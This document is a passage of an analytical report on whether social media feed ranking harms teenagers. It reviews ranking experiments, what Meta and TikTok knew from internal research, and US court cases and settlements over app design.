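To find out who is harmed, researchers need to decide before a trial which teenagers they expect to be most vulnerable, and recruit enough of them. Heavy use alone may not predict vulnerability well. In the 2020 experiment, people who used the apps more than average did not benefit significantly more from leaving, and neither did those who had felt worse at the start. The result for young women on Instagram is the clearest lead so far, but it comes from an unplanned comparison among adults.

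## How much of the effect comes from the ranking algorithm itself?

Unlike a deactivation trial, an experiment on ranking keeps the person, the app and the phone the same and changes only which posts appear and in what order. For a girl on Instagram, the effect of ranking is

ranking effect = W(Instagram with its usual feed) − W(Instagram with another feed)

where W is her wellbeing. The answer depends on the other feed. Ranking might look harmless next to a feed of the newest posts, and harmful next to a feed of videos she would have chosen in advance.

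A different feed can change both how long a young user scrolls and how each minute affects her. Suppose she scrolls for 60 minutes a day and each minute lowers her wellbeing by 0.002 SD, for a total of 0.12 SD. With another feed, she scrolls for 48 minutes and each minute lowers it by 0.0015 SD, for a total of 0.072 SD. She gains 0.048 SD, half from scrolling 12 minutes less (12 × 0.002) and half from seeing better posts (48 × 0.0005). If she spends those 12 minutes on TikTok instead, she may lose the half that came from scrolling less.

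### Facebook and Instagram in time order

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, tested ranking on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. For three months, some consenting users saw the newest posts first, while others kept the usual feed.

Participants with the time-ordered feed spent about a fifth less time on the platform than those with the usual feed. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, participants with the usual feed spent 73% more time a day than the average monthly user in the United States, while those with the time-ordered feed spent 37% more. But Fortune (2023) reported that people with time-ordered feeds spent more time on TikTok, YouTube and other sites, so they may have moved to other ranked feeds.

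The length of the trial may have mattered too. The blog post *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions* suggests that use kept falling over the months. People who log in less also post less, so they get fewer likes and comments and have less reason to log in again. If so, a trial of a week or two would underestimate how much ranking increases use.

Chronological feeds also changed what people saw, for both better and worse. The changes in the table are relative, so the 68.8% rise in untrustworthy sources on Facebook was from 2.6% of the feed to about 4.4%.

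| Type of content | Facebook: average share of feed | Facebook: change with time order | Instagram: average share of feed | Instagram: change with time order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 5.3% | +4.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 1.3% | +22.1% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.6% | No decrease |

Guess and colleagues found no significant change in polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes. Their abstract mentions no measure of wellbeing. The experiment is good evidence that ranking keeps adults on an app for longer, but it doesn't show whether ranking affects their mental health.

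Chronological order may also be a poor alternative to test. In *What Can We Learn from the First Studies*, Iyer and Schroeder (2023) point out that Facebook's stock of posts includes everything from every group a user has joined, and that ranking stops the most active posters from flooding the feed. They expect that a feed of only friends' original posts, newest first, would perform very differently. Ravi Iyer had worked at Meta for more than four years. The problem would be worse on TikTok's For You page, where showing the newest videos first would produce a stream of random uploads. Limiting the page to accounts a user follows would leave new users with nothing to watch.

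### Feelings while reading

Two experiments on Twitter, now X, measured how ranking affects people's emotions. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 American users in February 2023. One set contained the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown the user, and the other contained the ten newest from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

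The ranked tweets made readers angrier by 0.27 SD, more anxious by 0.12 SD and sadder by 0.09 SD, but also happier by 0.12 SD. For political tweets, the increase in anger was 0.37 SD. The researchers had expected ranking to make people happier and less angry, because platforms test whether their algorithms keep users coming back.

Users wanted to see the ranked tweets only slightly more than the newest ones (0.06 SD), and they wanted the ranked political tweets less (−0.18 SD). Yet Twitter's tests had shown that ranking made people spend more time on the site. This is direct evidence that engagement can rise without users getting much more of what they want.

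Milli and colleagues also built a third feed for each user from the same tweets, using the ten that the user said they most wanted to see. This feed made people happier and less angry, sad and anxious than Twitter's ranking did. That is partly to be expected, since people presumably want tweets that make them feel good, and they reported their wishes and their feelings in the same survey. The feed also contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Ranking by stated preference could be a more serious problem for a girl with anorexia, who may say that she wants dieting videos.

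In the summer of 2024, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 American X users who installed a browser extension that could change their feeds as they scrolled (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024). A language model flagged posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or contempt for democratic rules. For one week, the extension moved these posts further down some people's feeds and added more of them to other people's feeds. Control groups kept their normal feeds.

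People rated their feelings from 0 to 100 in short surveys inside the feed. Anger fell by 5 points and sadness by almost 4 when they saw fewer hostile posts, and anger rose by 5 points and sadness by 4 when they saw more. Calm and excitement did not change. People spent about as long on X as before, so the posts probably caused the change in mood. Participants' expectations are unlikely to explain it, because 74% noticed no effect of the extension on their experience.

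When the researchers surveyed people again after the week, they found no significant difference in emotions. The effect may have faded quickly, or the final survey may have been too coarse to detect it, since it asked people to recall a week's emotions on a five-point scale. A one-week trial is also too short to show whether small increases in sadness add up.

### Wellbeing after weeks and months

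Longer trials have found no clear effect of ranking on adults' general wellbeing. In 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed and a time-ordered one, so researchers could test ranking without the company's help. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. A total of 4,965 people completed the experiment.

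Among people who had been using the time-ordered feed, those who switched to the ranked feed engaged with X more, by 0.14 SD, and their wellbeing was 0.03 SD lower (margin of error roughly −0.10 to 0.04). Among people who had been using the ranked feed, switching to time order changed wellbeing by −0.01 SD (roughly −0.05 to 0.03). So turning ranking off could still improve wellbeing by 0.03 SD, half of what people gained by leaving Facebook in the 2020 deactivation experiment. The participants averaged about 50 years old, so the result may not apply to teenagers.

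A trial that turns ranking off may also underestimate the harm ranking has already done. In the political results, switching to the ranked feed moved people's opinions in a conservative direction, but switching it off did not move them back. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following afterwards. Another possible explanation is that the two groups differed in personality. But if Gauthier and colleagues are right, a girl who follows dieting accounts because the algorithm once showed them to her would still see their posts after ranking was turned off.

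*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings for up to five months of a six-month experiment, using a browser extension to change what 9,386 American adults saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. One ranking favoured posts that showed compassion or careful reasoning and moved insults and outrage down. Others added news or replaced political posts.

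On average, the new rankings changed wellbeing by −0.003 standard deviations, with a margin of error from about −0.04 to 0.03. The estimate is precise enough to rule out all but a very small average effect of these changes. But the researchers designed most of the rankings to reduce political hostility, and the extension worked only in desktop browsers, where participants spent about eight and a half minutes a day on the three sites. It also did not move advertisements or uncaptioned videos. These conditions are very different from those of a teenager watching short videos on her phone for an hour.

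People in the experiment also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (0.038 SD), mainly those whose feeds contained added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes. A company could replace engagement ranking with a well-intentioned alternative and still make its feed less pleasant.

Iyer and Schroeder describe an internal Facebook study in which large changes to ranking also had no detectable effect on wellbeing. They argue that this doesn't prove ranking is harmless, because general attitudes and moods rarely respond to a short change in one app. They recommend that researchers also ask about specific experiences, such as whether a person saw something upsetting. That is sensible, but the 2020 deactivation experiment did find a benefit using general questions about mood. The average effect of ranking on adults' wellbeing is therefore probably small, though it could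 still be large for a few of them.

### Short videos, autoplay and messages

None of these experiments removed autoplay or endless scrolling, so their results concern ranking alone. Facebook varied another feature, notifications, in a long test, but it measured use rather than wellbeing. Researchers would need to vary both ranking and other features in the same trial to compare their effects fairly.

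Researchers can test the ranking algorithm's effect by running their own video site. *WatchLens* (2026) describes such a site, with 1,000 popular short videos from five categories. In a trial, everyone's home feed drew equally on all five categories, but once people opened a video, one group got recommendations from the same category and the other got a mixture. The results suggest that the type of recommendations affected how long people watched a video and whether they went on to another, and that these effects built up over a session. Researchers control every part of a site like this, but its library is small and users have no friends on it, so it can't reproduce ordinary use of TikTok.

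Companies can run such trials on their own apps with far more people, as Kuaishou did with its watch-time method. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports an experiment that randomly varied recommendations on one of China's largest short-video apps, which has over 400 million daily users. The paper doesn't name the app, which may also be Kuaishou. The researchers made the change temporary to separate its immediate effect on users from the effect of what the recommender system learned during the experiment. This matters for any trial that ends by restoring people's old feeds. If a boy has watched calmer videos for two months, the system will have learned from that, and his "usual" feed may differ from the one he started with.

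To account for messaging, researchers could remove recommended videos from some teenagers' Instagram but leave messages and friends' posts, while other teenagers kept the whole app. Comparing the two groups would show how much recommended videos add to any harm or benefit from contact with friends. It would not show whether personalisation is to blame, because a feed of random videos might be just as hard to leave.

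### Why outsiders struggle to test this

Guess, Milli, Piccardi, Gauthier and Stray all studied adults, mainly to learn how feeds affect politics. Adults are easier to recruit through survey companies and can consent for themselves. Several of the experiments took place around American elections, when feeds contain unusually large amounts of political anger. This research hardly covers body image, sleep or self-harm.

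Browser extensions give researchers some independence from the companies, but they don't work inside phone apps, where teenagers do most of their scrolling. They also mostly rearrange posts the platform has already selected. Piccardi and colleagues didn't have access to X's full set of posts, so they could add hostile posts only by taking them from other participants' feeds. Simulated accounts avoid the need for consent, and Zhou and colleagues used one to trace how browsing the comments on harmful videos affected later recommendations. But simulated accounts can't be used to measure effects on mood.

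Gauthier and colleagues did not need X's permission, but they relied on most participants to report whether they had stayed on the assigned feed. A platform can also change its algorithm during a study without telling anyone. Working with the company solves these problems but makes researchers depend on it for access and data. In the 2020 election project, Meta could reject a study design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds, and the academics had final say over what they published. But the project existed because researchers at Meta had proposed it, and outside researchers received platform-wide data only in aggregated form.

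Under the EU's Digital Services Act, approved researchers can request data from the largest platforms to study risks to society, including risks to minors. Viewing records would show which videos a consenting teenager received and how long she watched them. Records of the companies' own tests could be even more useful, because companies already assign users to different feeds at random. Researchers who could link those assignments to surveys could compare the groups without running their own experiment.

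The law that gives researchers a right to data doesn't let them change anyone's feed, but it does require these platforms to offer a feed that is not based on profiling. Researchers could pay randomly chosen teenagers to use that feed, much as Gauthier and colleagues did with adults on X. The research foundation in Meta's settlement could contribute most by arranging for feeds to be randomly assigned within Instagram, with independent researchers choosing which outcomes to measure and publishing the results.

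### A decisive trial

A convincing trial would recruit teenagers who already use a short-video app and randomly assign them to one of four versions for several months:

| | Autoplay and endless scrolling | No autoplay, with a stop after 20 videos |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual personalised feed** | The app as it is | Only the features change |
| **Non-personalised feed of popular videos** | Only the ranking changes | Both change |

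Comparing the rows gives the effect of personalised ranking, and comparing the columns gives the effect of the features. The trial would also show whether ranking and the features are worse together, for example because an endless feed is hard to leave only when the recommendations are good. All four versions would keep the same messages and safety filters.

A fifth group could keep the usual feed with a daily limit, set so that its members watch for as long as the group with the non-personalised feed and the usual features. Any remaining difference between those two groups would come mostly from which videos they watched. A sixth group could keep messages and friends' posts but lose recommended videos.

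Researchers would need to record use of every app on teenagers' phones, to see whether they moved to another feed. They would also need records of the videos each person saw, objective measures of sleep, and questionnaires on depression, anxiety and body image, repeated after the trial ended. Friends should have the same version where possible, much as the Bradford trial assigns pupils in groups.

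The main difficulty is the number of participants needed. With about 12,500 teenagers across the four main groups, the trial could reliably detect an average effect of 0.05 SD from either ranking or the features. To detect an extra effect of that size from combining them, it would need about 50,000 teenagers, and more if researchers assigned friends together. A company could easily change that many feeds, but it would be hard to get consent from the teenagers and their parents, and to keep the teenagers answering questionnaires.

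A smaller trial could still be worthwhile if it focused on the teenagers most likely to be harmed. If personalised ranking worsens symptoms by 0.2 SD in girls who already have signs of an eating disorder, a trial could detect this with about 400 girls using the usual feed and 400 using one without personalised ranking. Doctors would have to monitor the girls throughout.

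## What did the companies know, and why did recognition come late?

Unlike outside researchers, Meta and TikTok have records of what each person watched and can change millions of feeds at random. They surveyed teenagers and ran experiments for years before outsiders saw any results. Those results reached the public through a whistleblower, a botched redaction and lawsuits, so critics and lawyers chose most of the documents that are now public. The documents are still the best evidence of what executives had heard and when.

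### Early warnings

In the summer of 2017, an intern at Facebook surveyed 1,300 users for a research note titled "Have we made people addicted to Facebook?" The note estimated that nearly 200,000 people were addicted. The intern asked to discuss it with Adam Mosseri, then head of News Feed, who declined. This account comes from *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief that American school districts filed against Meta, TikTok, Snap and Google. The brief presents one side's case, though it quotes internal documents and sworn testimony at length.

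That November, two former Facebook executives publicly criticized the company. Sean Parker, an early president, said Facebook's creators had set out to take up as much of people's time and attention as they could. "God only knows what it's doing to our children's brains," he added. Four days later Chamath Palihapitiya, a former vice president, said "dopamine-driven feedback loops" were damaging society. Neither man offered data on teenagers. Mark Zuckerberg later testified that he had seen the headlines about Parker's remarks but had not looked into them.

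### The death of Molly Russell

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died on 21 November 2017. The inquest did not end until 30 September 2022, when the coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that she had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of on-line content".

According to Walker's *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths*, algorithms produced "binge periods" of images, videos and text, some of which Molly Russell had never asked for. Some of the material romanticised self-harm, and some discouraged her from talking to people who might have helped. Walker, the coroner, found it likely that this material had worsened her mental health and contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way".

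This finding concerns one girl who was already ill, and it does not establish that she would have lived if her feed had been different. But the coroner had evidence of what she had seen, which surveys of screen time do not provide. STV News' *Schoolgirl Molly Russell died from 'negative effects of online content'* reports that a Pinterest executive told the inquest the site was "not safe" when Molly used it, while a Meta executive considered posts that the family said encouraged suicide to have been safe for her to view.

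Walker recommended that the government consider an independent regulator, age checks, and separate platforms for adults and children. By then Meta had been promising to deal with the problem for more than three years. In February 2019 Mosseri, by then head of Instagram, said that the app did not allow content that promoted self-harm, and that it used technology to find and remove such content. Two months later, according to the plaintiffs' brief, an internal document reported that recommendations on Instagram's Explore page were showing suicide or self-injury content to more than 315,000 people a day. Nick Clegg, the company's head of global affairs, wrote that year of being "slightly shocked" by the gap between its public commitments and its internal work.

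### What Instagram asked teenage girls

In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal began publishing the Facebook Files, a series based on internal documents from Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee. She also gave the documents to Congress and the financial regulator. They included 19 internal studies of teenagers' health, according to *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023).

*Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021) quoted the best-known finding, from a 2019 slide: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." The survey behind it covered 22,410 users of different ages, by the plaintiffs' count. Users reported whether they had experienced each of 12 problems and, for each one they had, whether Instagram made it better, made it worse or had no effect.

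Within two weeks, Facebook's head of research replied in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (Raychoudhury, 2021) that "one in three" referred only to girls who already had problems with body image. If 400 out of 1,000 girls had such problems, for example, about 130 would say Instagram made those problems worse. On the other 11 problems, more girls said Instagram helped than hurt.

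| Problem the girls reported | Instagram made it better | No effect | Instagram made it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 57% | 34% | 9% |
| Loneliness | 51% | 36% | 13% |
| Anxiety | 40% | 48% | 12% |
| Suicidal thoughts and self-harm | 38% | 49% | 13% |
| Body image | 22% | 45.5% | 32.5% |

(For the last two problems, the "worse" figure is what remains after the other two answers.)

The correction was fair, and the Journal's headline was stronger than the survey could support. But Facebook also weakened its own defence when it added notes to the slides in *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*, warning that the answers are subjective perceptions and cannot show cause. If so, the favourable answers cannot show that Instagram relieves loneliness either. A girl who opens the app when she feels lonely may feel better that evening and still see less of her friends over the year.

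Both sides also presented the same results in opposite ways. The plaintiffs report that one in five teenagers said Instagram made them feel worse about themselves. Raychoudhury reports that eight in ten American teenagers said it made them feel better or made no difference. The Journal wrote that 13% of British and 6% of American teenagers with suicidal thoughts traced those thoughts to Instagram, while Raychoudhury noted that this was about 1% of everyone surveyed. That is roughly 26 of some 2,600 teenagers.

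Facebook also objected that some of the research involved only 40 teenagers. The claim that teenagers blamed Instagram for anxiety and depression did come from focus groups with 40 teenagers, all chosen because they were struggling. Other studies were far larger, including a survey of more than 50,000 users in which 48% of teenage girls said they often or always compared their appearance with other people's on Instagram.

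In March 2020, Facebook researchers warned internally that the Explore page, where an algorithm chooses the posts, could send users deep into harmful content. Facebook's research on teenagers in 2019 and 2020 consisted of surveys, focus groups and diaries, so the warning was not based on a comparison of different feeds.

On the day the Journal's story appeared, Newton (2021) wrote for Instagram in *Using research to improve your experience* that "we stand by this research". After seeing the notes on their slides, some of the researchers felt that the company did not. One wrote that it should "stop throwing your researchers under the bus".

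### A survey of bad experiences

In May 2023 the US Surgeon General, Vivek Murthy, said in an advisory, *Social Media and Youth Mental Health*, that social media could not yet be called sufficiently safe for children. He cited a study of about 6,600 Americans aged 12 to 15, in which those who used social media for more than three hours a day had double the risk of poor mental health. The study followed people over time but did not assign their use at random. TikTok staff had cited research with the same figure in internal memos. Murthy also asked companies in the advisory, which had no legal force, to share their data with independent researchers.

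Six months later Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who had returned as a consultant, told the Senate about a survey his team had designed. Roughly 238,000 Instagram users described what had happened to them on the app in the previous seven days. Of those under 16, 13% said they had received unwanted sexual advances, The Record reported. Béjar also told the senators that executives had known of the dangers to children and chosen not to act, according to The Washington Times (2023).

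The plaintiffs' brief gives further results from what appears to be the same 2021 survey. In a single week, 6.7% of users saw content about suicide or self-harm, and 8.4% of those aged 13 to 15 saw someone harm themselves or threaten to. Meta publicly reported that content breaking its rules on suicide and self-harm made up at most 0.05%.

The plaintiffs call this misleading, but both figures could be accurate. If 0.05% is a share of views, as such figures usually are, one view in 2,000 breaks the rules. A person who sees 140 posts in a week then has a chance of

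1 − (1 − 0.0005)¹⁴⁰ ≈ 6.8%

of meeting at least one. Some of what users reported may not have broken the rules, and exposure is probably concentrated among certain people. For a parent, though, the share of children who see such content is much more useful than the share of posts, and Meta published only the second.

Asking about specific events also avoids much of the trouble with the body-image survey. A 14-year-old can report that a stranger sent her a sexual message without judging whether Instagram caused her low mood. But Béjar's survey measured exposure and could not show how much lasting harm followed, and sexual messages from strangers raise different questions than video ranking does.

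### Project Mercury

In late 2019 Meta designed a month-long deactivation experiment on Facebook and Instagram, codenamed Project Mercury. Its researchers, working with the survey company Nielsen, planned to combine questionnaires with records of phone use.

In the 2020 pilot, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta then ended the project and did not publish the results. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, later told Reuters that the method was flawed (Insurance Journal, *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege*, 2025). According to Legal Reader, Stone said the pilot was meant to overcome expectation effects, in which people feel better because they expect to, but failed.

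The same objection applies to most deactivation trials, but some of Meta's staff did not find it sufficient. Clegg doubted that expectations could explain the whole effect, and one researcher insisted that the study showed a causal effect on social comparison. Another employee worried that not publishing a bad result would make the company look like the tobacco firms that had kept their findings on cigarettes secret.

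The brief gives neither the number of participants in the pilot nor their ages, so the pilot alone is weak evidence about teenagers. Its result points in the same direction as that of the much larger 2020 experiment by Allcott and colleagues. Meta employees also worked on that experiment, which was eventually published, so the company did not suppress every unwelcome result. But it withheld the pilot's result from legislators who were asking for evidence.

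In December 2020 the Senate asked Facebook whether it could determine if heavier use by teenage girls was correlated with signs of depression. Facebook answered "No." The plaintiffs call this a lie. A pilot with users of unstated ages does not prove the answer was a lie, but in 2018 the company matched survey answers from 20,000 American users to records of their behaviour, and it could presumably have done the same with teenage girls and a depression questionnaire.

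### Research on compulsive use

In that 2018 survey of problematic Facebook use, 3.1% of users were severe cases and 55% were mild ones. Meta published the 3.1%, calling it an upper bound, but left out the mild cases. A year later, its researchers surveyed 42,000 people in several countries with revised questions. They classed 12.5% as problematic users, meaning people who very often felt guilty or out of control about their use and whose use very often harmed their sleep, relationships, parenting or productivity. According to the plaintiffs, Meta never published that figure.

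The fourfold difference shows how much such estimates depend on the questions asked, a problem outside researchers also face. Most of these users were presumably adults, but in a 2023 survey that included 30,000 teenagers in 12 countries, about 20% of the young Instagram users reported difficulty controlling their use.

TikTok's research became public by accident. In October 2024, 14 state attorneys general sued the company and blacked out the confidential parts of their complaints. The blacked-out text in Kentucky's complaint could still be copied and pasted, and Kentucky Public Radio did so. Allyn, Goodman and Kerr (2024) then reported on about 30 pages of it for the American broadcaster NPR in *States probed TikTok for years*.

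According to one TikTok document, people form a habit after watching 260 videos. Kentucky's investigators reasoned that because videos can be as short as 8 seconds, an average user could become addicted in under 35 minutes. This is a poor inference because few people watch only 8-second clips and, according to the plaintiffs' brief, TikTok was describing 260 videos over a user's first week. At the median of about 90 videos a day, a user would take almost three days to reach 260. A habit is also different from an addiction, as Anderson and Wood's work on Instagram shows.

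Other documents are more damaging. In TikTok's 2020 surveys, many users said they had tried to cut down or quit because they were spending too much time on the app. In 2021 its safety staff called compulsive use "rampant" and wrote that it was correlated with anxiety and with poorer memory and analytical skills. The staff mention no sample or test in the quoted passages, so they may have been summarising outside research. These passages are strong evidence of what TikTok believed, but much weaker evidence that its videos damage memory.

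TikTok employees also ran audits like those by journalists and campaigners. One employee followed several accounts that posted about pain and sadness, and reported that the feed turned negative after 20 minutes. The employee had been in good spirits beforehand and felt sadder afterwards. This was one person with a test account, but the result matches what Jamie and colleagues found with 30 accounts in 2026.

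TikTok spokesman Alex Haurek told NPR that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes outdated documents out of context. He also listed safeguards, including private accounts for under-16s and default screen-time limits, though TikTok's own test had found that the limits barely reduced use. Meta likewise says that its critics quote selectively and that it has made real changes to protect teenagers.

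Some of those changes did little. When Instagram tested hiding the number of likes on posts, in an experiment called Project Daisy, employees found no change in users' overall wellbeing. Wells and colleagues reported that executives still argued for offering the option, partly because the press and parents would see it as a sign that Instagram cared.

### Why it took so long

Meta set targets for time spent, so overuse looked like success inside the company. Zuckerberg told Congress three times that teams had no such goals, but in the school districts' case he confirmed that a 12% rise in time spent was one goal in a 2016 document. According to internal documents, ranking raised time spent in Facebook's app by 40%. A researcher who reported that heavy use was hurting people was therefore asking colleagues to give up what the company rewarded them for. A former Instagram researcher told the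 Journal that researchers were "standing directly between people and their bonuses."

Some Meta employees saw that the goal used for ranking might affect teenagers differently. One wrote that optimising for sessions "naturally distributes more harm to teenagers", and according to an internal slide, bullying, self-injury and violent content was more than twice as prevalent for teenagers as for the average user. Teenagers also behave differently from other users, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of ranking, but Meta could have tested that effect by experiment.

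Outside researchers could not check what the companies knew because they had no access to the data. Jonathan Haidt visited Facebook in January 2020 to discuss teenagers' mental health, and said later that nobody mentioned internal research showing a problem. When two senators asked for that research in August 2021, Facebook called it proprietary. Executives cited studies from the Oxford Internet Institute that had found little correlation between social media and depression. Andrew Przybylski, who led those studies, was asking the companies for data. "People talk about Instagram like it's a drug," he told the Wall Street Journal. "But we can't study the active ingredient."

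Even with data, academic research is slow. Braghieri and colleagues published their study of Facebook's arrival at colleges in 2022, about 17 years after the events it describes. The results of the 2020 deactivation experiment appeared in 2025. By then, Instagram had gone from friends' photographs to strangers' videos. Safety work inside Meta also fell behind. According to testimony in the plaintiffs' brief, the software that detected self-harm content was very ineffective on short videos, and Meta launched Reels in 2020 without fixing it.

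American law also kept company documents out of public view. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) generally prevents people from suing an online service over what its users post. Companies have argued that it covers most claims about harm to teenagers because the harm comes from content. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that, in the school districts' case, the court ruled out claims about endless feeds and algorithms that promote addictive engagement. It allowed claims about matters such as age checks and parental controls. Those claims were enough to take the case to the stage at which companies must hand over internal records.

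In the same order, the judge refused to keep the business documents it cited under seal and said she would generally do the same for any document more than three years old. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and Google negligent (EPIC's *Jury Finds Meta and Google Negligent in Landmark Social Media Addiction Case*), and in August Meta settled with 47 states for $17 billion (PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

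The Molly Russell inquest took almost five years in Britain, where Section 230 does not apply, so immunity cannot be the whole explanation for the delay. According to the campaign group Clean Up the Internet, companies resisted disclosing what she had seen, and had avoided disclosing such information in some earlier inquests.

Finally, scientists did disagree. Zuckerberg was right when he told Haidt in 2019 that the research was contradictory. Orben and Przybylski had just published a study that found a tiny association between technology use and wellbeing. But Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media* distinguishes between whether social media has affected a whole population and whether it is safe for teenagers. Béjar's survey is mostly about safety, so a dispute about average effects was no reason to withhold it.

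Haidt and Rausch have since collected 31 internal Meta studies on a public website, and they present the question of product safety as a mock civil case (After Babel's *Mountains of Evidence*). The collection makes the studies much easier to check, but it contains only those that whistleblowers leaked or litigation exposed. The number that found harm therefore does not show what Meta's research found overall.

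### An alarm for every new medium

Amy Orben offers a broader explanation for the delay in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020). Adults have worried in turn about novels, radio, television and video games. In 1941 an American paediatrician, Mary Preston, reported that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Orben argues that each time, public alarm leads politicians to ask for evidence, and psychologists start almost from nothing because they have no general theory of how technology affects children. Before they reach an answer, worry and funding shift to a newer technology.

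Recognition came late in large part because people who remembered the scare over video games had some reason to discount the one over Instagram. Researchers also spent years correlating wellbeing with "screen time", a measure carried over from television that captures almost nothing about what a feed recommends.

The argument does not show that the present alarm is mistaken. If researchers abandoned earlier questions without settling them, the end of public worry about radio is weak evidence that radio was harmless. Unlike a half-hour radio serial, a personalised feed also adapts to each child and need not end. Nor does public panic explain why researchers at Meta and TikTok, who had far better data than the public, raised many of the same concerns in private.

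Orben complains that good evidence about new technologies arrives too late to guide policy. Results from the Bradford trial she now leads will come about nine years after TikTok reached the United States. She does not conclude that new technologies are safe.

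## What have courts decided, and what have companies agreed to?

When a family sues, a judge or jury has to decide on the available evidence and cannot wait for the results of the Bradford trial. In March 2026, American juries decided against Meta twice in two days. To reach a jury, the plaintiffs first had to get past Section 230.

### Suing over the design instead of the videos

Section 230 bars courts from treating online services as "the publisher or speaker" of what somebody else posts. The victim of a libellous letter can sue a newspaper that prints it, but if a user posts the same letter on Facebook, the victim can generally sue only the user.

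Lawyers for families therefore turned to the law on defective products. They argue that a company designed its app carelessly, for example by having it send a child notifications at one in the morning. The company could fix that without removing any posts, so the claim does not treat it as a publisher. An early success was *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a case about three young men who died in a speeding car shortly after one of them opened a Snapchat filter that displayed their speed. A federal appeals court let the parents' case proceed because they were suing over the filter, not over anything a user had posted.

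Recommendation algorithms are harder to classify because they are part of the product but also select which posts people see, as a publisher does. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a mother sued after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting a "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. TikTok's For You page had recommended a video of it. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression, which Section 230 does not cover. The judges added that the result might have been different if the girl had searched for the video. They did not decide whether TikTok was liable, and sent the case back to the lower court.

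This reasoning could also help the companies. The Third Circuit relied on a Supreme Court decision from the same summer, which treated some curated feeds as speech protected by the First Amendment. If a feed is TikTok's own speech, TikTok can't use Section 230 to defend it but may be able to use the First Amendment. Other federal appeals courts have held that recommending posts is part of publishing them, and the federal judge in the school districts' case ruled out claims about endless feeds and addictive algorithms. Plaintiffs therefore have a stronger case when they challenge age checks or notifications than when they challenge ranking.

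In April 2026, the highest court in Massachusetts ruled in the state's case against Meta that Section 230 does not automatically shield companies from claims about how they design and operate their products, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta That Requires Design Changes* (2026). The court let the case continue but did not find that Instagram had harmed anyone.

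### The case of K.G.M.

K.G.M., a 20-year-old Californian, was the first person to win a jury verdict on the design theory. She had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap in Los Angeles, and TikTok and Snap settled before trial. Her lawyers argued that features such as endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and beauty filters had hooked her as a child and worsened her depression, anxiety and distress about her appearance. They also argued that the companies had failed to warn users of the danger, and they used internal documents to show what executives knew.

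Meta's lawyers blamed the plaintiff's problems on a troubled home life and pointed out that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube's lawyers argued that YouTube was a video service more like television than a social network, and that she had not been addicted to it.

Jurors had to decide whether each company had been negligent in designing or operating its app, and whether that negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. They also had to decide whether each company knew or should have known that its app was dangerous to minors, and whether it had failed to warn of the danger. Because of Section 230, they had to disregard the content of the posts and videos she had seen. Under California law, nine of the twelve jurors had to agree.

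On 25 March 2026 the jury found against both companies. It awarded $3 million in compensation and another $3 million in punitive damages after finding that the companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud. Meta's share of the $6 million was 70%, or $4.2 million, and YouTube's was $1.8 million. The trial judge denied a new trial in June, and appeals followed in July. The sum was small for both companies, but thousands of similar claims were pending, and lawyers on both sides use early trials to estimate what the remaining claims are worth.

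### New Mexico and the school districts

On 24 March, a day before the K.G.M. verdict, a jury in Santa Fe ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $375 million in civil penalties. The state had argued that Meta misled the public about the safety of its apps and exposed children to sexual predators. Much of its evidence concerned contact from strangers, which investigators had tested by posing as children online. The jury applied consumer-protection law, so it did not have to find that a feed had made any particular child depressed.

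In a later phase of the New Mexico case, a judge sitting without a jury considered whether Meta had created a public nuisance and what it should change. Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, reports that the judge ordered some design changes similar to those Meta later agreed to with other states.

School districts are suing to recover what they have spent on pupils' mental health. They have more to prove than K.G.M. did, because they must connect an app's design to pupils' problems, and those problems to the district's costs. The first such case against Meta, brought by Breathitt County in Kentucky, was due for trial in June 2026, but Meta settled in May, according to Fortune's *A school district’s lawsuit against Meta for mental health costs* (2026). In Bloomberg Law's *Meta Sidesteps School Social Media Lawsuit*, the district's lawyers said that 1,200 other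 districts still had claims.

### What a "substantial factor" is

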